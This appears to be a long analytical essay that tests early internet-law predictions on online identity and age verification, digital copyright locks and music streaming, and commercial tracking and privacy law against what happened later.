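Lee, who wrote after this reply appeared, wasn't persuaded. He argued that all three tools worked with the protocols of 1999, so they required no change to the internet's architecture, and no decision that year could have prevented them. He concluded that the internet was less malleable than Lessig thought and that it usually works better to wait for a technology to emerge before debating whether to regulate it.

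Lee was right about certificates, but he went too far on malleability. He wrote that only a rule requiring encryption of all traffic could have stopped network operators from inspecting it. Within about a decade, most web traffic was encrypted without any such rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and others had founded Let's Encrypt, which has given websites free certificates since 2015, and browsers had begun to warn people about unencrypted sites. Certificates eventually became universal, but they prove the website's identity to the visitor rather than the visitor's identity to the website.

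The critics also dismissed the single login too soon. In late 2008 Facebook had begun letting people sign in to other sites with their Facebook accounts, and Google and Apple later offered the same. This did much of what Passport had tried to do, and Facebook required real names. But using these logins was optional, and most sites still had no need to identify their readers.

### Can anything count against a warning?

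Lessig also wrote, in reply to his critics, that activists at groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union had proved his darkest predictions wrong "so far", and that his book had argued all along that such work was necessary.

That is a reasonable thing to say when giving a warning, but nobody can test a theory if both outcomes count as evidence for it.

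Lessig's own wording is slight evidence that he meant the identity claim as a prediction rather than a warning. ABA Journal's *Code v1 vs. Code v2* prints passages from the two editions side by side. In 1999 the book was about a change "and about how we might prevent it". The 2006 version of the sentence drops those words and describes a change "from a cyberspace of anarchy to a cyberspace of control". Both editions also say flatly that much of the early internet's liberty will go. By 2006 Lessig was defending the identity claim as a prediction, with growing confidence, so he can't easily recast it as a warning in 2009.

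The reply can also be checked by asking, in each case, whether campaigners plausibly changed the outcome. They plausibly did on encryption. Software companies and civil liberties groups fought the FBI's proposal, Congress never enacted it, and in 2000 the government relaxed its limits on exporting encryption. The evidence on Passport is mixed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, another group Lessig thanked, led a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission in 2001, and the next year Microsoft settled charges that it had exaggerated Passport's security. But shops had little use for the service and customers didn't like it, so it would probably have failed anyway.

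Countries where such groups had little influence provide another check. Chinese companies mostly waited for the state to order them to identify users, whereas they should have done so of their own accord if commerce was the driving force. The state issued a series of rules that ended in a 2017 law requiring platforms to verify users' identities. In 2025 China added a national online identity number, officially voluntary, along with an electronic certificate. South Korea's government began in 2007 to make large websites verify the names of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one company's services, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down a year later.

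Neither case fits the idea that business would demand identification if nobody resisted. In both countries, legislators or officials had to insist.

By 2009 Lessig had noticed that nothing in the mechanism would move governments to use their new powers fully, a gap he called a "hole." He filled it with Jonathan Zittrain's idea that an online catastrophe would give governments the political will to rebuild the internet. A senior official had told him that an "iPatriot Act" was already waiting. No such law has followed any of the large cyberattacks since then.

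### Child protection

Laws that required internet users to prove something about themselves eventually came, starting with pornography. Louisiana's took effect in January 2023, and Texas passed its own that year. The Texas law covers commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must use government identification or transaction records to check that visitors are adults. They can owe up to $10,000 a day if they don't, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access.

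In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. In the earlier cases, the Court had applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive method available. This time it applied a looser test because it found that the law burdened adults only incidentally. Under that test, the Court did not have to decide whether filters would work as well, the question that had been decisive in 2004. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought Texas should have to show that it had no better option, because some adults will give up lawful material rather than identify themselves to a pornography site.

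The majority stressed how much the internet had changed, noting that 95 percent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. But the opinion also shows that technology was not the main cause of the delay. Adult sites accepted credit cards as proof of age in 1997, and by 1999 tens of thousands of them used services that accepted a copy of a passport or driving licence. In Lessig's terms, the architecture was available early and the law caused the delay.

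At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time of the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) cautions that the Court has so far allowed different rules for adults and children only for sexual material, so it is unclear how far the decision helps states that want age checks on social media.

Other countries have gone further. Britain has required pornography sites to check users' ages since July 2025. The sites can use photo identification, credit cards or software that estimates age from a face. Since December 2025 Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The platforms can't make government identification the only way to prove age.

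Much of the industry fought these laws. A pornography trade association brought the Texas case, and Pornhub withdrew from Texas and most of the other states with similar rules. Lessig had been thinking of shops, which value known customers more than unknown ones, but a free site funded by advertising loses visitors whenever it demands identification. Easley (2026), in *Screening Speech*, estimates that compliance could cost the adult industry tens of millions of dollars a year. Firms that sell age checks view the laws more favorably. Meta has backed bills that would make the app stores, which Apple and Google run, check ages instead.

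Legislators who wanted to protect children created the demand for identification that Lessig had expected to come from commerce. Commerce still supplied most of the tools. The Texas ruling relied partly on the fact that online gambling, alcohol sales and car rental firms already used the same methods, although gambling firms had adopted them largely because the law required it. In Australia, platforms estimate users' ages partly from how they behave online, using data they originally collected to choose content and sell advertising.

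### Compliance and evasion

Lessig's principle of bovinity can now be tested, because millions of people have met one of these tiny controls.

In Britain, the number of people using a VPN each day rose from about 650,000 before the age checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025. It had fallen to around 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom. That is a lot of evasion, but it is small compared with the many millions of British adults who watch pornography online, which seems to support Lessig. VPN figures don't count people who avoided the checks by moving to sites that ignore the law, though, and many may have done so. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said that British visits had dropped by 77 percent, and in February 2026 it closed its sites to Britons who hadn't already verified their age, complaining that rivals were ignoring the rules. Aylo opposes the law, so its figures call for some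 caution.

American data suggest the same. A team led by David Lang compared Google searches in states with and without age-check laws. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, which largely withdrew from those states, had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for XVideos, a large site that hadn't complied, had risen by 48 percent, and searches for VPNs by about 24 percent. The study didn't measure visits, and the researchers couldn't tell adults from children. But many people seem to have switched to a site that didn't check ages instead of complying with the check or getting around it.

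Australia's regulator reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. By March it was investigating five of the largest services, and its survey of parents suggested that most children who had accounts on the biggest platforms before the ban still had them. Many had never faced a check, so this is evidence of weak enforcement more than of teenagers getting around the checks.

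Lessig argued that tiny controls work if they are enforced consistently, and he expected code to enforce them that way. These laws instead depend on regulators pursuing one site after another, and Ofcom has had difficulty collecting fines from foreign operators.

The checks have also created a risk that Kagan raised in her dissent. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age.

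### The four questions

Lessig was partly right about the problem. Most of the web still lets people read without identifying themselves, and the sites that don't usually require proof of age, not a name. But governments can now regulate online behaviour far more easily than in 1995, and he deserves extra credit for predicting this when most enthusiasts thought it impossible. At an anniversary event reported by Harvard Law School (2018), the law professor Ruth Okediji said that "Larry was right". Her judgement is fair on tracking but generous on the certificates.

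He was also partly right about the mechanism. His general theory, that governments would regulate people by regulating code, has held up well, and companies did build the location tools that courts later used. But the general demand for identification came from legislators rather than commerce, and many businesses resisted it.

He was wrong about the timing. In 1998 he described the shift to control as already under way and compared the internet's near future to Stalin's passports. The first American state law requiring age checks for online pornography took effect 25 years later. Certificates for ordinary people are only now arriving, and they are coming from governments. By the end of 2026, every European Union country is supposed to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet that can prove a single fact, such as being over 18.

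The remedy is undecided. Lessig wanted democratic governments to shape the code openly and build constitutional limits into it. For children, he proposed that sites label harmful material and that browsers on a child's computer block it, so that adults would not have to prove anything. Thierer called this censorship by "technocratic philosopher kings". California has since passed a law based on a similar idea. From 2027, operating systems there must ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and tell apps only the user's age group.

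## The prediction that software would enforce copyright

Lessig also expected code to replace law as the main protection for copyright, and he feared it would work too well. John Perry Barlow had predicted that copyright could not survive once works became digital. The music industry has published its revenue for every year since 1999, so these forecasts are easier to test than most.

### Wine without bottles

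Barlow's "The Economy of Ideas" appeared in *Wired* in March 1994. Boyle's collection reprints it as "Selling Wine Without Bottles", where the wine is the idea or the song and the bottle is the book or disc that carries it. Barlow argued that copyright had only protected the bottle. Printing a book took equipment and effort, so the authorities could usually find the pirates. A digital copy costs almost nothing to make, and the owner still has the original.

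John Perry Barlow thought most people had already stopped obeying copyright law. When he asked audiences who could honestly claim to have no unauthorised software on their hard disk, he never saw more than ten percent of hands go up. He predicted that existing intellectual property law would be "a smoking heap sometime in the next decade". Few writers of the period gave even a rough date.

Barlow still expected creators to earn a living. He wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, a rock band that let fans tape its concerts and became the largest concert draw in America. He thought buyers would pay for performance and service, in an arrangement like "ticket sales to a continuous show".

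He was inconsistent about technical locks. He noted that buyers had rejected copy protection on most software and that anyone who lawfully unlocked a work could pass it on to everyone else. Yet in his closing list of predictions, he wrote that encryption would be the basis of most intellectual property protection.

### How a trusted system works

Mark Stefik, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought Barlow had badly underestimated the locks. Stefik (1996), in *Shifting the Possible*, argued that authors and publishers could have "more, not less, control" over digital works than over printed ones. His method was the trusted system, a computer or program that reliably follows the rules attached to a work. A sale would go like this:

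1. The publisher attaches a list of rights to the work, in a language that machines can read. Xerox's version had sixteen kinds, including rights to copy, lend, play and print, and each could have its own price and conditions.
2. The buyer's machine sends the seller's machine a certificate from a registry that both recognise. The certificate contains the buyer's public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with that key, but only the machine holding the matching private key can read it.
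3. A thief might have copied the certificate, so the seller's machine encrypts a random message with the public key. Only the genuine machine can decrypt it and send it back.
4. The two machines agree on temporary keys, and the seller's machine sends the work in encrypted form.
5. From then on, the buyer's machine checks the list whenever someone tries to do something with the work. It charges the fee and proceeds, or it shows an error message.

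In Stefik's example of lending, Larry lends a digital book to his friend Bob for a week. Larry's copy becomes unreadable while Bob has the book. When the week ends, Bob's machine deactivates his copy and Larry's works again, even if Bob has gone on holiday and forgotten the book.

Stefik admitted that people could still photocopy a printed page or record a song from a loudspeaker. He wasn't very worried, because those copies would be worse than the original. But listeners soon accepted slightly worse copies in the form of MP3 files, which discard part of the recorded sound to make music small enough to send over the internet.

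### Fair use and the ban on breaking locks

Lessig took Stefik's design seriously and disliked what it would do to copyright. Copyright law deliberately limits the owner's control. Fair use lets a critic quote a book without permission, the first-sale rule lets a buyer resell it, and the copyright eventually expires. A trusted system includes these limits only if the publisher chooses to include them. Stefik himself doubted that designers would add a "Just trust me" button for people who wanted to make fair use of a work.

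Publishers can also use contracts to take such rights away. But a buyer can break an unreasonable contract and let a court decide whether to enforce it. Lessig pointed out that software gives buyers no such chance. He wrote in 1999, and again in 2006, that copyright would soon be better protected "than at any time since Gutenberg".

Lessig also saw that the law had never had to decide whether readers had always been free to lend and reread books because that freedom was valuable, or only because charging for each use would have cost too much. Julie Cohen, a law professor, thought it was valuable. By his account, she argued that people had a right to break digital locks that blocked fair use. She also wanted systems that charge for use to let people read anonymously. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, attacked the Clinton administration's plan to give the locks legal protection.

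Congress adopted the plan anyway, as section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section bans breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools to break either those locks or locks that control copying. Breaking an access lock can be illegal even when the use that follows would be lawful. In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that fair use excused breaking a lock. Every three years the Library of Congress can exempt particular uses, but an exemption does not let anyone supply the tools.

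Someone eventually breaks most digital locks, which was a practical weakness in Stefik's scheme. By late 1999, a Norwegian teenager and his collaborators had written a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. Section 1201 helped with this weakness by allowing film studios to sue people who distributed the program.

### Napster and the locked download

Napster opened in June 1999. Its servers indexed the songs on users' computers, and users sent the files directly to one another. About 26 million people were using it by early 2001. In a second *Wired* article, in 2000, Barlow wrote that "there will be no property in cyberspace".

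Record companies had already sued Napster, and a court order forced it to close in July 2001. Napster kept its index on its own servers, so a court could stop the service with an order to one company. Most of its successors had no central index. From 2003 to 2008 the American record industry sued or threatened about 35,000 people, but file sharing continued. Barlow had predicted this in 2000, writing that no law could succeed against a huge population that didn't support it and could easily evade it undetected.

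The record industry's software locks did no better. Apple's iTunes store, which opened in 2003, sold songs with limits on copying, but the record companies were selling the same songs on CD without locks. In 2005 Sony BMG tried to lock its CDs with software that hid itself on customers' computers and left them open to viruses, and it had to recall millions of discs. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, pointed out in February 2007 that online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion locked songs in 2006, while the record companies had sold more than 20 billion unlocked ones on CD. EMI gave up its locks in 2007, and in January 2009 Apple announced that the other big record companies would do the same.

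The record companies had another reason to give up on the locks, which had given control to Apple as the retailer. Songs with Apple's lock played only on Apple's devices and software, so every sale tied the customer more closely to Apple.

A few months after Apple's announcement, Adam Thierer wrote in Cato Unbound that copy locks had "failed miserably" and that piracy was rampant. He cited this as evidence against Lessig's prediction, and he was right about music downloads.

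### How the money came back

Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from $22.3 billion in 1999 to $13.1 billion in 2014, then rose to $31.7 billion in 2025, according to the *Global Music Report* (2026) from IFPI, the record companies' international trade body. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. The 1999 total would be about $43 billion in 2025 dollars, so revenue is still roughly a quarter below its peak.

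Piracy caused only part of the fall, and economists still dispute how much. Another cause was that listeners who wanted one song could now buy it for 99 cents instead of buying the album.

Subscriptions restored the music industry's revenue. Spotify launched its streaming service in 2008. It had 15 million subscribers around the start of 2015 and 263 million in 2024, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*. By 2025, IFPI counted 837 million users of paid accounts across all services. Subscriptions made up 52.4 percent of revenue, and downloads and other digital sales made up 2.5 percent.

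A music subscription closely resembles Barlow's ticket to a continuous show. It is also a trusted system of the kind Stefik described, because the service encrypts its songs, logs every play, and stops playing a subscriber's saved songs when the payments stop. Stefik had even suggested a fixed fee for unlimited playing and a player with only a play button. Most listeners pay one monthly price, though some observers at the time thought prices might become as complicated as airline fares.

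Streaming seems to have reduced music piracy because it was easier than file-sharing. The market research firm NPD estimated that 33 million Americans downloaded music from file-sharing networks in 2005 and 21 million in 2012. Nearly half of those who had stopped or cut back said the main reason was free, legal streaming. Court orders also helped by shutting down LimeWire, one of the most popular file-sharing programs, in 2010.

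The same explanation seems to fit film and television. One music subscription covers almost everything, but viewers need several to follow the programmes they want. MUSO, a firm that tracks piracy, counted about 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024. Television accounts for the largest share. Copy protection on streaming services stops ordinary subscribers from saving a film, but pirated copies still appear online within hours of release.

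Spotify needed licences because the record companies could have shut it down with lawsuits, as they had done with Napster. Barlow was right that people would pay for access and convenience, but he did not expect copyright to determine who could sell them.

### Where the locks held

Software locks have lasted longest where one company controls the store, the software and often the device, as with Amazon's Kindle e-books. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after discovering that the seller had no right to sell them, which a bookshop could not have done with paperbacks. Libraries lend each copy of an e-book to one reader at a time, and the copy is returned automatically. In 2011 HarperCollins began selling libraries e-books that expire after 26 loans.

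The same happened with games as more of them came to depend on the maker's servers. In 2024 Ubisoft shut down *The Crew*, a racing game, and people who had bought it could no longer play. Much business software also runs on its maker's servers, so pirates have nothing to copy. Barlow predicted in 1994 that continuous online updates would leave pirated copies of software too out of date to be worth having.

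Makers of ordinary goods also tried to use section 1201, which the early writers had not expected. A printer company sued over chips for replacement toner cartridges, and a garage-door company sued over a rival's remote control. Both lost on appeal in 2004. But farmers needed an exemption in 2015 to get past the software locks on their own tractors, and in 2024 the Library of Congress granted another for repairing machines such as restaurants' soft-serve ice cream makers.

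Since 2007, YouTube's Content ID system has compared uploaded videos with a library of recordings that copyright owners supply. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take the advertising money. YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024 (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). Software made more than 99 percent of the 2024 claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Owners nearly always chose to take the money, and have earned over $12 billion this way.

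Content ID is close to what Lessig feared. A court deciding on fair use considers why someone copied a work, but Content ID only detects the match. Van der Sar writes that uploaders rarely dispute claims but win most of the disputes they bring. People probably dispute the claims that look weakest, so most undisputed claims may be correct. But if even one claim in a hundred were wrong, that would be 25 million mistakes a year.

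### The four questions

Barlow was partly right. Copying became nearly universal and the record industry lost two-fifths of its revenue, but copyright survived and Congress strengthened it. Samuelson and Kathryn Hashimoto, in a friendly tribute in Boyle's collection, also conclude that he was wrong to predict copyright's death. The lawyers who feared trusted systems were partly right too. Owners can now meter and withdraw works in ways that were impossible with printed books, but anyone who wants an illegal copy can usually find one, which was rarely true in the age of print.

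Barlow correctly predicted that cheap copying and public indifference would defeat enforcement against individuals, but he did not foresee how easily courts could reach companies. Stefik and Lessig correctly expected software to do much of the enforcing. It worked best on services that kept the works on their own servers, and locks on files that customers held mattered less.

Barlow correctly predicted that the crisis would come within ten years, but he also expected copyright to be gone by then, and it was not. Lessig got the timing wrong when he repeated in 2006 that near-perfect protection was about to arrive. Within three years, the record companies had abandoned locks on downloads, and streaming did not bring in most of the industry's money until the late 2010s.

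It is still unknown whether the proposed remedies would have worked. Barlow wanted a pause on new copyright laws, but Congress passed more. Lessig and Cohen wanted the law to protect fair use against digital locks, but Congress has allowed only exemptions that people must request again every three years.

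## The prediction that commerce would end online privacy

By 2000, several American law professors expected companies to keep records of almost everything people did online. One of them, Julie Cohen, wanted trusted systems to let people read anonymously. Scott McNealy, the head of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had said at a product launch in 1999 that consumers already had "zero privacy" and should get over it. The professors mostly thought that lawmakers could still act, so their articles were warnings as well as predictions.

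### How companies would build the profiles

Johnson and Post noticed in 1996 that online communication creates "vast new quantities of transactional records". They asked, for instance, whether a website could lawfully inspect a visitor's bookmarks. But they treated such questions mainly as another problem of jurisdiction.

In "Information Privacy In Cyberspace Transactions" (1998), Jerry Kang explained why there would be so many records by comparing a shopping mall with its online equivalent. A shopper in a real mall leaves a lasting record only if she pays by card. Online, the shops can record everything she looks at, in a form computers can sort and keep indefinitely. Such records can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Kang's example was someone whose visits to a discussion group reveal that he is gay. He also expected people to avoid lawful but unpopular activities if they thought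 someone was keeping track. Cohen developed this point in "Examined Lives" (2000), arguing that constant observation pushes people towards bland, conventional choices.

Joel Reidenberg argued in 1998 that technical settings make information policy much as statutes do. The setting that mattered most for privacy concerned cookies, small files that a website leaves on a visitor's computer so that it can recognise the computer later. Froomkin's *The Death of Privacy?* (2000) described how the advertising company DoubleClick used them. A web page may contain parts from several companies' servers, and each company can set its own cookie. DoubleClick supplied advertisements to many sites, so it could follow the same browser from one to the next and record what the person read. It didn't need the person's name, so this tracking didn't depend on the certificates that Lessig expected.

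Michael Froomkin, who taught at the University of Miami, also explained why people would accept the loss of privacy, which he attributed to "privacy myopia." In an example with invented figures, a shopper makes 1,000 purchases and values keeping each one private at about a cent. A complete profile is worth $50 to a data company, or five cents per purchase. A shop that offers her two cents' worth of frequent flyer miles each time will always get her consent and can always resell the data at a profit. Because she can refuse each disclosure but is never asked about the whole profile, she ends up with $20 in miles for a profile she might have paid $100 to prevent.

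Lessig focused on how cheap it had become to monitor people. In *The Architecture of Privacy* (1999), he described privacy as a balance between the part of life that others monitor and the part that they can search, and argued that technology does much to set that balance. In *Code* he contrasted gossiping neighbours, who forget things and get them wrong, with machines that keep complete records. He expected profiles to shape the people they described, because companies would offer people choices that fitted their profiles, and what they picked would then confirm those profiles. He also thought that cheap data would make it profitable to rank customers and treat them according to their rank.

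Paul Schwartz, then at Brooklyn Law School, argued in 1999 that competition would not protect online privacy. He gave a fuller account in *Beyond Lessig's Code for Internet Privacy* (2000), which imagines two consumers, Marc and Katie. Marc is rich and cares about his privacy, while Katie is neither rich nor worried. In a working market, companies would have to offer Marc more for his data than they offered Katie. In fact they got both people's data for little or nothing, because most people did not know it was being collected. Schwartz thought this would last, since consumers knew less than companies, found it hard to act together, had limited attention and often had no alternative.

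### The proposed remedies

Kang wanted to change the default rule so that a company could use a customer's data only as far as the transaction required, unless she agreed to more. He reasoned that the company knows what it wants to do with the data and can easily ask, whereas under the existing rule the customer would first have to find out what the company was doing. Froomkin thought companies would get consent too easily, because they write the standard forms and need only add a consent clause.

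Lessig proposed giving people a property right in their data, along with software that would bargain on their behalf. He wanted privacy to work like the sale of a car, where the owner can refuse to sell or name a price, and not like a crash, after which a jury decides what the damage was worth. Zang (2024), who lists several earlier proposals for data ownership, quotes his summary: "Property protects choice; liability protects transfer." The software was to be the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, which the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, was then developing. Each site would describe its data practices in machine-readable form, and an "electronic butler" in the user's browser would compare them with her wishes and negotiate.

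Schwartz first objected that Lessig was inconsistent, because he had attacked PICS, which also relied on labels and automatic filters. Lessig had seen the problem and answered that people should have less control over speech than over their own data. His answer is fair, because a reader who filters out every disagreeable opinion harms public debate, while someone who withholds her address does no obvious similar harm.

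The other objections were stronger. Schwartz expected people to leave privacy settings unchanged, just as many owners of video recorders at the time never set the clock and left it flashing 12:00. Whoever chose the default settings would decide how much privacy most people had. He also thought that a property right would produce bad bargains faster, since it would do nothing about the ignorance that had spoiled the market.

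Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained that Lessig had ignored much of the history of American privacy law. Since the 1970s that history had centred on fair information practices, rules that companies and agencies must follow when they handle personal data, whoever owns it. In June 2000 Rotenberg's group and Junkbusters, a consumer organisation, published "Pretty Poor Privacy", a report which argued that P3P would delay effective political action. McGeveran, who wrote about P3P in 2001, quotes the law professor Jessica Litman's view that the picture of easy bargaining was a "fairy-tale".

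Most of the field came to agree with the critics of treating personal data as property. Samuelson (2000), in *Privacy As Intellectual Property?*, suggested giving people a default right over their data that they could sign away, without calling it property. McGeveran (2013), in *Revisiting the 2000 Stanford Symposium in Light of Big Data*, asked what difference ownership makes if a person can sell her data by clicking "I agree" when she registers with a site. No country has tested data ownership on a large scale, but his question is hard to answer.

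Schwartz preferred a statute that would set some rules nobody could bargain away and require companies to get prior consent for everything else. The European Union had passed a privacy directive in 1995, but Froomkin doubted that it would do much for ordinary data because it let companies reuse whatever people agreed to hand over. He relayed a European scholar's account of people routinely signing away their rights without noticing, and concluded that even in Europe "the standard form triumphed".

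### What became of P3P

The World Wide Web Consortium adopted P3P in 2002, after dropping the negotiation feature. A site stated its privacy practices, and the browser could only accept or reject them.

Microsoft had already built part of the standard into its Internet Explorer browser. The browser looked for a "compact policy", a short string of codes summarising what a site did with cookies. By default, it blocked some cookies from outside companies whose codes were missing or unsatisfactory. It did not check whether the codes were true or even made sense.

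In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. They found errors on 11,176 of them, about a third, including 21 of the hundred most visited sites. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites had copied the same invalid codes, which people had recommended online as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. With its default settings, the browser accepted the cookies in 98 percent of the invalid cases. Google sent a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy instead of a valid code, and the browser accepted its cookies. Microsoft complained publicly about this in 2012 and dropped P3P from Windows 10 in 2015. The consortium retired the standard in 2018.

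Schwartz had predicted that users would ignore the settings. Most users probably did, but the settings failed because websites gave false answers and regulators did not punish the sites for it. The study found errors on 134 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. Froomkin had warned about such seals in 2000. RealNetworks had kept its TRUSTe seal after its music software sent the company, without disclosure, an identifier that could link a user's name to a listening history. TRUSTe explained that the seal covered only the website.

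A simpler version of the butler has since returned with legal backing. Global Privacy Control is a signal that a browser sends to every site to opt the user out of having their data sold or shared. California requires companies to obey it, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal. From January 2027, browsers will have to offer such a setting to Californians. McGeveran wrote in 2013 that technical protections might work if legal rules ensured that companies adopted and respected them.

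### Consent in Europe

The European Union replaced its directive with the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. A company needs a legal ground for every use of personal data, and consent counts only if people give it freely for a specific purpose. People can ask to see their data and, in many cases, have it deleted. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

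Most Europeans know the law through cookie consent notices, although a separate directive requires those. Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, had already argued that lawmakers were reducing the broad principles of the 1970s to narrow procedures such as notice and consent. By one well-known 2008 estimate, an average American would need 76 working days a year to read every privacy policy that applied to her. Cookie notices spared people that reading but did not make their consent much more meaningful. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined popular British websites that used one of five common consent tools and found that only about 12 percent met minimal legal requirements. In an experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the share of people who agreed by more than 20 percentage points. French regulators later fined Google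 €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them.

Froomkin was therefore right that companies would obtain consent easily, but it is less clear that myopia is the reason. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission, in a separate box with a plain option to refuse, before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. By most estimates a majority refused, and Meta said the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Froomkin had suggested much the same rule in 2000, with a separate agreement for data and no penalty for refusing. Apple imposed it before any legislature did, but exempted its own advertising business. French competition authorities cited that exemption against Apple when they fined it €150 million in 2025.

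Enforcement in Europe has been expensive for the largest firms and very slow. The law firm DLA Piper counted €5.88 billion in GDPR fines up to January 2025. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian group noyb complained that Facebook had moved users' permission for personalised advertising into its terms of service, again relying on a standard-form contract. The Irish regulator did not rule against Facebook's parent company, Meta, until January 2023, when it fined the company €390 million after other European regulators had overruled its draft decision. Meta tried a different legal ground, then offered Europeans a choice between tracking and a monthly fee. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over that choice under the Digital Markets Act.

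The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against automated auctions for advertising space, estimated in 2022 how often companies in these auctions broadcast details of what a person was viewing or where the person was. The average was 747 times a day for an American and 376 for a European, leaving out Facebook and Amazon. Europe has a smaller advertising market, so privacy law can't explain the whole difference.

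### The American states and the data brokers

Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998, but as of 2026 it had not passed a general privacy statute for business. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians objected that it would override their stronger state law. Another attempt failed in 2024.

California's statute took effect in 2020, and about twenty states now have something similar. Most let companies use ordinary data until the customer objects, the opposite of the default Kang and Schwartz wanted. These laws generally leave enforcement to state officials. Froomkin had recommended giving people fixed damages and the right to sue, because a person whose data a company misuses can rarely prove a financial loss. Illinois did this in 2008 for fingerprints and face scans. Facebook paid $650 million in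 2021 to settle a case under that law, and later that year it shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. Few privacy laws have produced such a clear change. Illinois has since reduced the damages that companies can owe.

Froomkin reported in 2000 that a single firm, Acxiom, held personal and financial data on almost every consumer in the United States, Britain and Australia. Acxiom is a data broker, a company that trades in information about people who are not its customers. When the Federal Trade Commission studied nine brokers in 2014, it found that one had 3,000 classifications for nearly every American consumer.

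The most impressive forecast in Froomkin's article is in a footnote by Phil Agre, who taught information studies in Los Angeles. In December 1999 Agre predicted a market in "spottings", in which anyone could buy a record of where another person had been. Investigators would first demand such records in kidnappings, and soon divorce lawyers would do so routinely. Agre imagined that strangers' devices would do the spotting, but people's own phones turned out to be enough. Many apps pass on a phone's location, and brokers buy it. In 2021 a Catholic news site used commercially available data to link the phone of a senior official at the American bishops' conference to the gay dating app Grindr, and he resigned. Kang had described almost exactly this harm in 1998.

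Froomkin also noted that General Motors had fitted more than six million vehicles with crash recorders, which it had kept secret until shortly before he wrote. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that the company was sharing details of customers' driving with brokers, who sold them to insurers, and that some drivers' premiums had risen. The Federal Trade Commission then barred General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

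McGeveran had suggested regulating the decisions companies make with such data, using credit reporting law as a model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying that law to many data brokers in December 2024, but withdrew the plan five months later. California now runs a website where a resident can tell all of the more than 500 registered brokers to delete her data with one request. Brokers have had to act on these requests only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

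### Elephants and mice

Peter Swire, a law professor who became President Clinton's chief adviser on privacy in 1999, predicted which firms would obey privacy laws. "Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy" (1998) divided them into two groups. Elephants are large companies with major operations in a country, which cannot escape its laws but are powerful enough to change them. Mice are small firms that multiply quickly and can reopen elsewhere when someone shuts them down. Swire stood by this distinction in "Elephants and Mice Revisited" (2005), where he argued that courts had heard so few of the cross-border disputes scholars had expected partly because the mice were too hard to catch.

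The GDPR's largest fines have all gone to large companies with European offices, the kind Swire called elephants. These fines also count against Johnson and Post's doubt that any one government could control the people who hold the records. Clearview AI is the best-known example of what Swire called mice, small operators that are hard to regulate. But size matters less than Swire's categories suggest. Spain's regulator has issued hundreds of fines, many of them to small local businesses, which can't escape its jurisdiction either. Goldsmith's test, whether a firm has assets within the state's reach, predicts enforcement better than size does.

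Swire's remark about the elephants' weight has held up well. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's privacy law. Strict rules can also help large companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the GDPR took effect, but that the biggest suppliers gained a larger share of what remained.

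### The four questions

The predicted problem arose, and companies now track most of what people do online, and much of what they do elsewhere, more thoroughly than a reader in 1998 would have found plausible. But McNealy's claim of "zero privacy" was too strong, because encryption, which Froomkin had counted among the more promising defences, now protects most web traffic and many private messages.

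The scholars were mostly right about how commerce would weaken online privacy. Outside advertisers tracked people across sites, and consent became a formality. In Froomkin's model, shops sell data to firms that compile profiles, which describes data brokers well. It fits Google and Meta poorly, because they collect most of the data themselves and sell advertisers access to people rather than the profiles.

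Early internet law scholars were partly right about timing. Commercial tracking was already under way when they wrote, and it grew quickly. Froomkin thought that nearly everyone might "soon" live in the equivalent of a goldfish bowl, but this took until smartphones spread about ten years later. He also reported that engineers hoped to make floating sensors one millimetre across by 2001, which they did not achieve.

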